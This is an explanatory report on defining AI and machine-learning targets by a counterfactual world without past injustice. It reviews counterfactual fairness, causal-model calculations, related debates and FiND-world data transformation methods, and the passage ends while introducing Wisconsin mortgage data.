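# Can alignment targets be defined by how the world would be absent past injustice?

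## What would it mean to aim an AI system at a world without past injustice?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to, or as they should. Designers choose an *alignment target*, which is what a system should aim at, and try to build a system that aims at it. *Value specification* is the task of stating that target precisely enough to train or judge a system by it.

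Some proposed targets rest on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would be true if something had been different. For example, a lending model might learn from decades of loan records in a society where banks and employers discriminated by race. Its designers might want it to decide as a lender would in a *corrected world*, rather than continue the pattern in those records. A corrected world is the actual world as the designers suppose it would be without a given injustice or its effects. The same idea can apply to hiring, policing, and the text and images used to train chatbots and image generators.

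### Alignment targets and their specification

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls choosing a target the normative part of alignment and building a system that meets it the technical part. The targets he compares include a user's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, as well as moral values. These can conflict, since a system can follow an instruction to the letter and miss what the user meant, or do what the user meant and still harm the user. Gabriel argues that designers cannot avoid the choice by having the system infer values from a large body of human behaviour. People's conduct and beliefs can be mistaken, so a record of them does not settle what anyone ought to do, and designers would still have to decide whose behaviour to include. Aiming at a corrected world is a response to the problem of mistaken behaviour. The system would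 still learn from what people do, but in a world without one source of error, past injustice.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define an alignment target more strictly, as a data structure that designers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training optimises. By that standard, most talk of undoing injustice does not yet define a target. They quote a statement that won support in a public exercise in writing principles for a chatbot, which says the AI should "actively address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases", and they ask whether such statements express values, policies or vague aspirations. The statement does not specify which injustices count, or what a system that had rectified them would output.

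Vagueness of this sort is common. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable behaviour in language systems, and its annotators labelled the papers' alignment targets "underspecified" more often than they used any other label. Narrower tasks need judgement too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an attempt to remove stereotypes from word representations, which cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide which link was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

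### Why accurate predictions carry injustice forward

Injustice can make records false. If managers rate women below men who do equally good work, a hiring model that learns from those ratings will underrate women, and better measurement would help. But Hellman (2020) points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that injustice can also produce the traits that accurate records contain. In one of her examples, Darnell's salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender who worries about relying on income switches to credit history, health and marital status. Darnell does badly on those too, quite possibly because of the same discrimination. Low pay can damage a person's credit, discrimination can damage their health, and men with low salaries marry less often. None of the entries in Darnell's file is false, so more accurate data would not help him.

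Past injustice can also affect the outcome that a lender wants to predict. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a well-qualified job applicant whom a prejudiced employer turns away. Without a job, the applicant is more likely to default on a loan. Even a model that predicted every default correctly would therefore give such people lower scores.

Police records can have both problems at once. In another example from the same paper, a city predicts crime from arrests. Segregated housing has separated residents by race, and neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so a clean record may only mean that the person wasn't caught. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how such data can reinforce themselves when officers stop one group more often, record more drug offences in that group, and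 cite those records as grounds for stopping it more. Even if a police force corrected these distortions, an accurate map of crime would still reflect the effects of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to residents of minority neighbourhoods. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, trace a chain from redlining through segregation, disinvestment, poor schools and scarce jobs to concentrated poverty and more crime.

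Whether a model of this kind counts as fair depends on what it is compared with. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) distinguishes comparing it with real human decisions, which sometimes discriminate, from comparing it with hypothetical decisions in a world without discrimination. An accurate lending model may do better than a prejudiced loan officer but still do badly compared with decisions in that hypothetical world.

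### How to compute a counterfactual

To work out what would have been the case, researchers in machine learning mostly use *structural causal models*, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A model of this kind contains observed variables, such as a person's group, schooling and savings. It also contains background factors, which stand for everything that the model leaves unexplained. And it has one equation for each observed variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors:

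Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of Vᵢ, and Uᵢ for the background factors that bear on it.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the model. It replaces the variable's own equation with Vᵢ = v and leaves every other equation unchanged. Kusner and colleagues liken this to a randomised experiment, in which the experimenter assigns the treatment. Intervening differs from observing when, for example, the region where people grow up affects both their group and their savings. The observed gap in savings between groups then mixes the effect of region with the effect of group. Setting the group by intervention does not change region, so the remaining gap reflects only the effect of group.

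A small example shows how the calculation goes for one person. Let G be a loan applicant's group, 0 or 1, and suppose that savings in thousands are

savings = 50 − 20G + U

where U is everything else that bears on savings. Let U average zero in both groups, so that average savings are 50 in group 0 and 30 in group 1. An applicant from group 1 has savings of 35. What would this applicant have had in group 0? The answer takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction.

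1. Infer the background factors. The equation gives 35 = 50 − 20 + U, so U = 5.
2. Change the variable. Set G to 0 and leave the equation for savings as it was.
3. Recompute. Savings = 50 − 0 + 5 = 55.

The result is 55 rather than 50, the average for group 0, because the applicant had 5 more than the average in group 1 and keeps that margin. In realistic models, the evidence rarely determines U exactly, so the inference gives a probability distribution over values of U, and the answer is also a probability distribution.

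The counterfactual depends heavily on the equation, which data alone cannot establish. Loftus and colleagues explain that different structural equations can predict the same result for every experiment and still imply different counterfactuals. Suppose U varies symmetrically around zero, in the same way in both groups, and the factors that raise savings in group 0 lower them in group 1. Savings are then 50 + U in group 0 and 30 − U in group 1. The spread of savings within each group is unchanged, so the bank's records fit both versions equally well. But the applicant's 35 now implies that U = −5, and the applicant would have had 45 in group 0. Most people would reasonably find this version far-fetched, but they would be relying on a view about how people come to have savings rather than on the bank's records.

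### Changing the person or changing the past

The three steps moved one applicant from group 1 to group 0 and left society as it was, so the gap of 20 between the groups stayed in the equation. This is an *attribute change*. In a *history change*, the injustice never happened and society is different, so the equation may have to be different too.

The two can give different answers. Suppose three-quarters of the population belong to group 0, and the gap exists because the law once took property from group 1 and gave it to group 0. Without that transfer, both groups might average 45, and everyone's savings would be 45 + U. The applicant would then have 50, rather than the 55 that the attribute change gives. A member of group 0 who actually has 55 would also have 50. Suppose instead that the law only kept group 1 from earning, and group 0 gained nothing. Without that law, everyone might have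 50 + U, and the applicant would have 55, the same as under the attribute change. Today's savings records are the same in both cases. Both cases also assume that U would still be 5, but U includes things like schooling and the parents' work, and a different past would probably have changed some of those.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, similarly distinguish an attribute change from a corrected world. An attribute change switches a person's group but leaves the real world's causal relations in place. In the corrected world, which they prefer, the person keeps their group, but membership no longer affects the outcome relevant to the decision. Loi and colleagues imagine a different history, asking whether a ZIP code would still predict creditworthiness in a world without residential segregation. They think it probably would not.

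Researchers often compute the attribute change even when their concern is the history. One reason is convenience, since a dataset often has a column for race or sex but none for redlining, and nobody has records from a world where redlining never occurred. The law also encourages this approach by naming *protected attributes*, characteristics such as race or sex on which decisions should not wrongly depend. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) observes that causal work on fairness usually starts from an imagined intervention on one of these attributes. A more principled reason is that protected attributes, as *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes them, "summarize the historical processes" that fairness researchers want to address. If an injustice affects a person only through their group, then moving the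 person to the other group removes its effect on them.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the substitution in an example about university admissions. In the example, girls face barriers in early schooling that lower their entrance exam scores. Changing an applicant's sex in the model therefore also changes her score, since a boy might have met different barriers, and the paper presents the result as a correction for historical barriers. This makes sense only if the score changes with the attribute. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing an applicant's race but not the ZIP code may produce a combination that hardly occurs in the real population.

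Counterfactual fairness also uses the attribute change, since it requires that the prediction for a person be the same as if their protected attribute had been different. Kusner and colleagues describe their method as "removing historical biases as a by-product", but the attribute change alone can't guarantee that. In the admissions example, it gives one girl the score she would have had as a boy, in a society that still holds girls back. It doesn't determine what scores girls and boys would have had if schools had never held girls back, and the boys' scores might have been different too.

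### Four requirements

An alignment target based on a world without past injustice has to meet four requirements. This report first describes what machine learning has tried so far, then tests each requirement in turn.

The imagined change to the past must be specific. "Had there been no racial injustice" could describe an enormous number of different pasts, so a modeller has to pick one, with a date and a list of wrongs to remove. It is also unclear what should change and what should stay the same when a modeller changes only a single applicant's race, though this seems more exact. Race affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, and it may partly consist of such things.

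There must also be a definite answer to what would follow from the change. The applicant's savings came out at 55, 50 or 45, depending on assumptions that the bank's records could not settle. Better evidence might narrow that range if there is a correct figure. Otherwise, the system is aiming at a figure that depends on what its modellers happened to assume.

Even if everyone agreed on 50, the applicant, the bank and its other customers would still need a moral reason to accept that figure as a standard. A world without one injustice can contain others, and nobody owes people everything that a different past would have given them. The target therefore depends on an account of *rectification*, which means putting right the present effects of a past injustice. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that their own corrected world rests on normative choices, including which attributes to protect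 and which differences between people should count. A designer who adopts such a target still has to answer the normative questions in alignment.

The target also has to guide action in the actual world. Even if a bank knew for certain that the applicant would have had 50, the applicant would still have 35 and would have to repay the loan from that. The bank could approve the loan, lower the interest rate, look for a public guarantee or refuse, and the figure of 50 does not determine which it should choose.

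## How does counterfactual fairness remove the effects of race or sex from a prediction?

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. Many definitions of fairness at the time compared statistics across groups, such as loan approval rates. Kusner and colleagues wanted their definition to account for how the data came about, so they based it on a structural causal model.

### The definition

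Let A be a person's protected attribute, X their other recorded features, and Y the outcome to predict. The model's prediction is Ŷ, and U again stands for the background factors. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible prediction y, and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

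The arrow marks an intervention. Both sides start from the same person's actual data. The attribute keeps its actual value on the left, while the predictor on the right uses the features that the three-step calculation gives for a′. For the loan applicant, a fair predictor has to make the same prediction for "group 1, savings 35" as for "group 0, savings 55".

The requirement applies to each person separately. Kusner and colleagues reject a weaker rule, which would require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's attribute changed, because a model could satisfy it while treating half the population much worse for their race and the other half much better. However, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, anyone who applies the stronger rule must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Here, the causal model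 determines which ones.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting race from the data is a simple way to stop a model from using it, but can make the model's predictions less fair. Kusner and colleagues show this with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The insurer knows the colour of a car but not how aggressive its driver is. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents.

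Suppose a driver's taste for red is measured by a score, X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. The number of accidents, Y, depends only on aggressiveness, so Y = U. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 2 but only the first belongs to that race, their scores are 3 and 2. A model given only the score will predict more accidents for the first driver. If the model is also given race, it can learn to subtract A from X, which gives 2 for both drivers.

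The supplement to Kusner and colleagues' "Counterfactual Fairness" proves this for any linear version of the example. If X = αA + βU and Y = γU, ordinary regression on both X and A gives X a weight of γ/β and A a weight of −αγ/β. The effect of race cancels, so the prediction is γU for everyone. The insurer therefore has to give the model each driver's race to keep race from affecting the price.

Ordinary regression works here only because race has no effect on accidents. In another example from the paper, discrimination affects how well graduates do after university, so Y = γU + ηA. Regression on X and A then produces predictions that still depend on A. Lending and policing resemble this case more than the red car example, because past injustice affects defaults and arrests as well as the features that predict them.

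### How to build a fair predictor

The *descendants* of a variable are all the variables that it affects, directly or through others. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute. Intervening on the attribute can affect only its descendants, so a prediction computed from non-descendants stays the same.

Few recorded features qualify, because race and sex can affect schooling, work, health and credit. Background factors always qualify, since by definition nothing else in the model causes them, but nobody can observe them directly. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three levels of assumption:

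- **Level 1** uses only recorded features that the attribute does not affect. The modeller needs to know roughly what causes what, but needs no equations.
- **Level 2** adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features with some randomness. The modeller infers a probability distribution over their values for each person.
- **Level 3** gives each feature an exact equation with an error term, and the predictor uses the error. For the loan applicant this is the 5 by which their savings exceed the average for group 1.

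Higher levels draw more information from each record but need stronger assumptions. Given a causal model, training then goes as follows.

1. For each person in the data, draw several possible values of the background factors from their distribution given that person's attribute and features.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each draw.
3. Fit a predictor that takes only the background factors and the non-descendants of A, and choose its parameters to minimise the error in predicting Y.
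4. For a new person, infer the background factors in the same way and report the average prediction.

Step 3 uses the recorded outcomes, however unjust the process that produced them. The method restricts what the predictor may use but does not change its training data, whereas other methods transform the data before training.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. They wanted to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grades (GPA). They believed that race and sex affected all three, so they could not use Level 1.

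The Level 2 model, Fair K, assumes that a hidden variable called knowledge affects the exam score and both sets of grades, and it predicts from knowledge alone. The Level 3 model, Fair Add, estimates each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then predicts using only the differences between the actual and estimated figures. A student who did better than the average for their race and sex therefore gets a higher prediction. The comparison measured root mean squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better.

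| Model | What it uses | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Differences from predicted scores | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were only about 5 to 6 per cent larger than the full model's. It is harder to establish whether the models were fair, because nobody knows what grades these students would have earned as members of another race. The researchers assumed that their Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Neither model's predictions changed much with sex, because the fitted Level 2 model contained almost no effect of sex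 on exam scores or earlier grades.

The test therefore measures fairness on the assumption that the causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues defend it as the usual way to assess causal methods. That is reasonable for a new method, but a law school would need more. The model is built on the assumption that knowledge is independent of race. If segregated schools taught some students less, knowledge in the ordinary sense does depend on race, and the model's hidden variable must be something else.

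### Equations that no data can test

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. The rival equations for savings are a small example of this. Kusner and colleagues advise treating a model that has passed every available test as a conjecture that new data may overturn.

Their supplement shows how precise the results of such a conjecture can look. They modelled 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014, treating race and a hidden factor called "criminality" as the causes of searches, force and arrests. According to the model, arrests would have fallen from 5,659 to 3,722 if every man had been white, and risen to 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. They do not claim that the model has a solid theoretical basis.

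One response is to require fairness under several rival models at once. *When Worlds Collide*, a companion paper by the same four researchers (Russell, Kusner and colleagues), explains that exact fairness is too much to ask, because each model adds constraints until only a predictor that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy them all. In the loan example, suppose a predictor must be fair under just two models, the first equation for savings and the far-fetched rival that reverses the effect of the background factors. It must then treat the applicant like a member of group 0 with 55 and also like one with 45, so it can no longer tell people who save more than average from people who save less.

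Russell and colleagues therefore require only approximate fairness, meaning that changing the attribute moves the prediction by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, under every model on the list. During training, they add a penalty for each person and model where the change exceeds ε, and they increase the penalty's weight until enough people fall within the limit. They tested this on the law-school data and on records of people awaiting sentencing in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. With two causal models for each dataset, stricter limits reduced accuracy, but the predictors still did better than a constant prediction.

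"When Worlds Collide" rejects averaging over the causal models, because an averaged prediction could be very unfair under one of them. But its method protects against unfairness only under the models that someone has thought to include. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models and gives no way to obtain one.

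*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) covers audits in which it is unclear which variables cause which. It counts how many refusals would become approvals, and how many approvals would become refusals, if the attribute changed. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses no causal graph and instead matches each credit applicant with people of similar merit in the other group. This is easier, but it compares different people rather than the same person under two conditions. If discrimination has lowered one group's measured merit, the matching leaves that effect in place.

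### Is it the same as demographic parity?

*Demographic parity* requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group, for example the same rate of approval. Anyone with the records can check this without a causal model. Anthis and Veitch (2023) observe in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that such measures can be observed in real data, unlike counterfactuals. It would be convenient if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, because we could then check it the same way.

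Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. In the simplest models, counterfactual fairness implies parity because background factors are independent of the protected attribute, so a prediction that depends only on them has the same distribution in every group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, treat its output as the background factor, and let a new predictor return that output unchanged. The new predictor is counterfactually fair under a causal model built for the purpose.

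*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva 2024) rejects the converse, that demographic parity guarantees counterfactual fairness. Silva, one of the four original authors, objects that calling a number a background factor does not mean it would stay the same if the person's group changed. In the loan example, suppose a bank adds 20 to the savings of everyone in group 1 before scoring them. Adjusted savings then have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Under the first equation, the applicant's adjusted figure is 55 in either group, which is fair. Under the far-fetched rival, it is 55 in group 1 but 45 in group 0, which is unfair. The bank's records are identical in the two cases, so parity alone cannot guarantee counterfactual fairness.

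Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that demographic parity may not be enough for counterfactual fairness once someone has fixed a causal model, and they consider the case in which the modeller can choose one. Silva is right that all the causal assumptions enter through this choice. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction also gives regulators a reason to worry, since a company that can pick its own untestable model could present any predictor that satisfies parity as counterfactually fair.

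Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods, which adjust predictions to have the same distribution in each group, beat three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva replies that Rosenblatt and Witter implemented Level 1 by just deleting race and sex, which is the approach the red-car example was meant to discredit.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) redraws the random part of a person's features when their group changes. For example, a student whose noisy neighbour disrupted their homework does not keep that neighbour in the counterfactual. Under the paper's stated assumptions, counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people who share the same inferred background factor. Developers can achieve this parity by adjusting a trained model's predictions, with statistical guarantees for finite samples.

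### Fair and unfair paths

The basic definition removes every effect of the attribute, but some effects may be acceptable. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were accepted at a lower rate overall and tended to apply to more competitive courses. They argue that a predictor may take the choice of course into account if that choice was free. They therefore define a *path-specific* version, in which the modeller marks the causal paths that count as unfair and the counterfactual changes the attribute along those paths only. Features on the other paths keep their actual values.

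*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) describes a case in which race affects educational opportunity, which affects both a student's preparation for college and their test score. A college might accept differences in preparation but object to differences in access to test coaching. To compute the counterfactual, the college would hold preparation at its actual value, change race, and recalculate the test score with the opportunities the student would then have had.

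The choice of paths is a moral judgement, and it can decide the result. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects would not accept the choice of course at Berkeley as free. Someone who wants to undo the effects of segregated schooling would object to holding preparation fixed, since poor preparation is one of those effects.

### Does everyone end up worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues also study what happens when a college applies such criteria to admissions. They consider stakeholders who all want more graduates but differ in how much, if at all, they value admitting more students from an underrepresented group. They prove that for almost every possible distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or one of several related criteria is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means that there is another policy with the same number of places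 that all these stakeholders would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternatives produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

Counterfactual fairness did especially badly in the simulation, because the only policies that satisfied it were lotteries, which gave every applicant the same chance of admission whatever their score. The college saw only race and a test score, and any applicant might have had any score as a member of the other race. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, the two can be equal only if everyone in the other group also has that highest chance. Everyone in the applicant's own group must match the other group's average, so they must have the same chance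 too.

The argument fails if changing race shifts every score by a fixed amount. The first equation for savings does this by putting everyone in group 1 exactly 20 lower. A bank could then be counterfactually fair by approving people above 50 in group 0 and above 30 in group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, but whether a bank may use thresholds or must hold a lottery can still depend on an equation that the bank cannot test with its data.

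Silva's note, which responds to other papers, distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college could use counterfactually fair predictions of grades as one input and then set a minimum intake from some backgrounds. The theorem does not cover that procedure, because Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criteria only to decisions. They had some reason to, since Kusner and colleagues at one point describe Ŷ as "the actual decision of giving the loan", and Silva concedes that the original paper sometimes blurred predictions and decisions.

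The theorem also covers only stakeholders who care about who graduates and who gets in. It leaves out people who think a college owes each applicant a correction for past injustice, even if fewer students graduate. For people who judge policies by their results, the theorem is a strong reason to pursue those results directly, as Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts their finding and compares each group's graduation rate under a policy with the rate if the college did not exist. This baseline is also counterfactual, but it removes the college rather than the injustice.

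### Decisions that follow one another

Many systems make a series of decisions about the same person. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* extends counterfactual fairness to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take at each step. Its main example is PowerED, a study of patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning system chose whether each patient got a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor, based partly on the pain they reported. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the system might underestimate their pain and assign them fewer calls from counsellors.

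The extended criterion requires that, at every step, the system would choose each action with the same probability if the patient had belonged to another group. The method estimates the patient's counterfactual state by matching ranks. For example, a patient who reports more pain than 70 per cent of comparable patients in their own group is given the pain score at the same rank in the other group. The method repeats this each week, using each counterfactual state to estimate the next. It then trains the system on the patient's states for every group and on rewards averaged across the groups.

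An earlier method assumed that background factors are simply added to each score. Matching ranks requires only the weaker assumption that a higher value of the background factor means a higher score in every group. This rules out the far-fetched alternative in the loan example, where the best savers in group 1 would have been the worst in group 0. The assumption is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The criterion also holds a patient's past treatments fixed, although the patient might have received different ones as a member of another group.

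### A prediction that fits neither society

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, found the most accurate predictor that is still perfectly fair, for models in which a person's features and group determine the background factors exactly. It averages the best unconstrained prediction for the person as they are and the best one for their counterpart in the other group, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Suppose the applicant with savings of 35 has a 20 per cent risk of default, and the counterpart in group 0 with savings of 55 has a 12 per cent risk. Three-quarters of the population belong to group 0, so the fair prediction for both is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 12 = 14 per cent.

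Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy. For numerical predictions, the extra squared error is the variance of the attribute multiplied by the average squared gap in expected outcomes between members of different groups who share the same background factors. Accuracy therefore falls most where group membership makes the most difference to people's outcomes.

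In society as it is, the 14 per cent is too low for the applicant and too high for the counterpart. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that fair predictions do not directly change that society. If banks lend to women and men on equal terms but customers keep avoiding women's businesses, those businesses will still fail more often. Kusner and colleagues hope that fair lending would gradually weaken such prejudice, but that is a claim about the future effects of lending.

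The figure also does not estimate the risk in a society without the injustice. Its weights come from the sizes of the groups today, and both risks come from today's borrowers. If the law had never taken property from group 1, the risk for both people might have been 10, 12 or 15 per cent. Counterfactual fairness requires only that the two receive the same prediction, and as Silva notes, a bank could meet that requirement by flipping a coin.

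## How is a model trained on data from a corrected world?

Counterfactual fairness limits the information that a predictor may use, but the predictor still learns from outcomes that injustice helped to produce. Developers can instead estimate what each record would contain in a corrected world, including the outcome, and then train an ordinary model on those estimates.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl call their corrected world "fictitious and normatively desired", or *FiND* for short. In this world, people keep their actual race and sex, but neither affects the outcome, directly or through other features. For example, a woman's sex has no effect on her savings, the amount she asks to borrow or her chance of repaying.

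A looser version leaves acceptable causal paths in place, as path-specific counterfactual fairness does. The experiments described below use the strict version. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) defend the strict version in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, arguing that many laws forbid discrimination through any causal path.

### Reasons for choosing this world

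The argument for the FiND world starts from Aristotle's principle that fair treatment means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. For a loan, applicants might count as equals if they are equally likely to repay. If race or sex affects that likelihood, the FiND approach uses the likelihood in the corrected world instead. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) justifies this step by citing social norms and laws against distinguishing between people by protected attributes, and infers that two people who differ only in their group should count as equals.

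Aristotle's principle gives this argument little support, because a bank that compares applicants by their actual risk of default can also claim to treat equals equally. The appeal to law is stronger, but a ban on refusing people because of their race does not obviously require a lender to ignore every difference that race has helped cause.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, offers a more direct reason by setting out a view of equal opportunity on which decision makers should discount differences between people caused by past injustice. This view would support correcting an applicant's savings if discrimination had reduced them, but not every correction in the strict FiND world, which also removes effects of race or sex that involve no injustice.

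Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe a similar world without using a causal model. Leininger and colleagues explain that this approach separates people's true characteristics, which nobody can observe directly, from the records that describe them. Under the assumption that "we're all equal", groups are essentially the same in their true characteristics, and differences between groups in the records come from bias. A fair decision would then depend on the true characteristics.

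In the FiND world, every group also has the same rate of repayment or approval. Leininger and colleagues say that equal rates are justified if we assume that the actual differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. That is a strong assumption, because one group might have lower average savings simply because more of its members are young and have had less time to save.

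Equal rates also depend on the assumption that nothing in the causal model affects group membership. If the region where people grow up affected both their group and their savings, groups could still differ in a world where group membership had no effect on anything.

### How to transform a record

Nobody has data from the FiND world, so developers must estimate it from real data. They choose a reference group and replace everyone else's values with those at the same rank in that group. For example, if someone's savings are at the 80th percentile of their own group, developers replace that figure with the 80th percentile of savings in the reference group.

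Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker do this with a method called *residual-based warping*. Suppose that age affects savings, group membership does not affect age, and group 0 is the reference group. The method then transforms an applicant's savings as follows.

1. Fit one model that predicts savings from age in group 1, and another that does so in group 0. Suppose that for 40-year-olds the predictions are 30 and 50.
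2. Subtract the prediction for their own group from each person's actual savings. A 40-year-old applicant from group 1 with savings of 35 has 5 more than predicted.
3. Rank this difference within the applicant's own group. Suppose that 5 is at the 80th percentile in group 1.
4. Find the difference at the same percentile in group 0. Suppose that it is 8, because savings vary more in that group.
5. Add it to the prediction for group 0. The applicant's transformed savings are 50 + 8 = 58.

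If the differences varied equally in both groups, step 4 would give 5 and the result would be 55, as in the original savings example.

The developers repeat this in causal order for every variable that the attribute affects, ending with the outcome, which they predict from the transformed features. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the models work with probabilities, and a cut-off turns the final score back into yes or no. Some recorded defaults therefore become repayments. Records from the reference group stay as they are.

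Next, the developers train a model on the transformed data without using anyone's group as an input. When someone from group 1 applies, the developers transform that person's features in the same way before giving them to the model.

Plečko and Meinshausen's method, *fairadapt*, also preserves ranks, but it estimates whole distributions with a more flexible technique, quantile regression forests. It first sets each person's attribute to the reference value, which produces a "fair twin". Warping changes only the features and the outcome. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker consider this an advantage because philosophers have criticised the idea of intervening on race or sex. Both methods still need a causal diagram in which race or sex affects other things.

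Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker tried warping on 1,000 German credit records, with men as the reference group. One 22-year-old woman had small savings and had asked for a loan of 1,567. Her warped record had larger savings and a loan of 2,095, and her predicted chance of being a good credit risk rose from 58 to 79 per cent. Warping did not change a 57-year-old man's record, but his predicted chance fell from 91 to 87 per cent because the new model was trained on women's warped records and no longer used sex.

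### The choice of reference group

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker acknowledge that using men, women or something in between as the reference group would be "equally valid" as a way to remove the effect of sex. When they switched the reference group from men to women in a simulation, people stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the general level of the predictions changed. That change would matter a great deal to a bank that approves everyone above a fixed score, but little to one that makes a fixed number of loans to the applicants with the best scores.

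Their advice is to move the smaller group to the level of the larger one, because estimates from more data are more reliable. That is a sensible statistical rule, but the choice also implies a claim about how the injustice affected each group, and group sizes are no evidence for that. In the original savings example, moving group 1 to the level of group 0 gives everyone average savings of 50. This is correct if the unjust law held group 1 back and group 0 gained nothing. If the law instead transferred property from group 1 to group 0, both groups would have averaged 45 without it, so the right reference level lies between their actual averages. Moving group 1 up to 50 would then credit people with more property than there was to share.

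Both methods also assume that injustice did not change people's order within their own group. Suppose the law took 40 from some families in group 1 and nothing from others. One applicant has savings of 25 and would have had 65 without the law. Another has 35 and would have had the same. Moving both up by 20 gives them 45 and 55, which wrongly puts the applicant whose family lost nothing ahead. Both figures are wrong, but a comparison of group averages could not detect this because their average of 50 is correct.

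### Simulations

In a simulation, researchers can generate data for both the real world and the corrected one, then compare the transformed real-world data with the data from the corrected world. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker ran 1,000 simulations of credit applications. On average, warping reduced the gap between men's and women's predicted chances of being a good credit risk from 11 percentage points to close to zero. They then gave the methods a causal diagram that wrongly left out an effect of sex on age. In this test, the gap fell from 17 points to about 4 after warping and 6 after fairadapt.

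These results show that the methods can work when the diagram is right. They do not show that the FiND world is the right target, because the researchers produced their simulated corrected world by giving women values from the men's distributions, which is what warping is meant to do.

Leininger and colleagues ran 25 simulations, each with 10,000 credit applications, and compared models trained on the original data, the true FiND data and data transformed by each method. They repeated the comparison with real mortgage applications, for which nobody knows the true FiND data.

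### Mortgage applications in Wisconsin

The real data came from 83,808 loan applications that Black and non-Hispanic White borrowers made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9 per cent of the White applicants and 48.6 per cent of the Black applicants. In the assumed causal diagram, race affected the size and purpose of the loan, the applicant's debt ratio and the lender's decision. Age and sex were the only other features.

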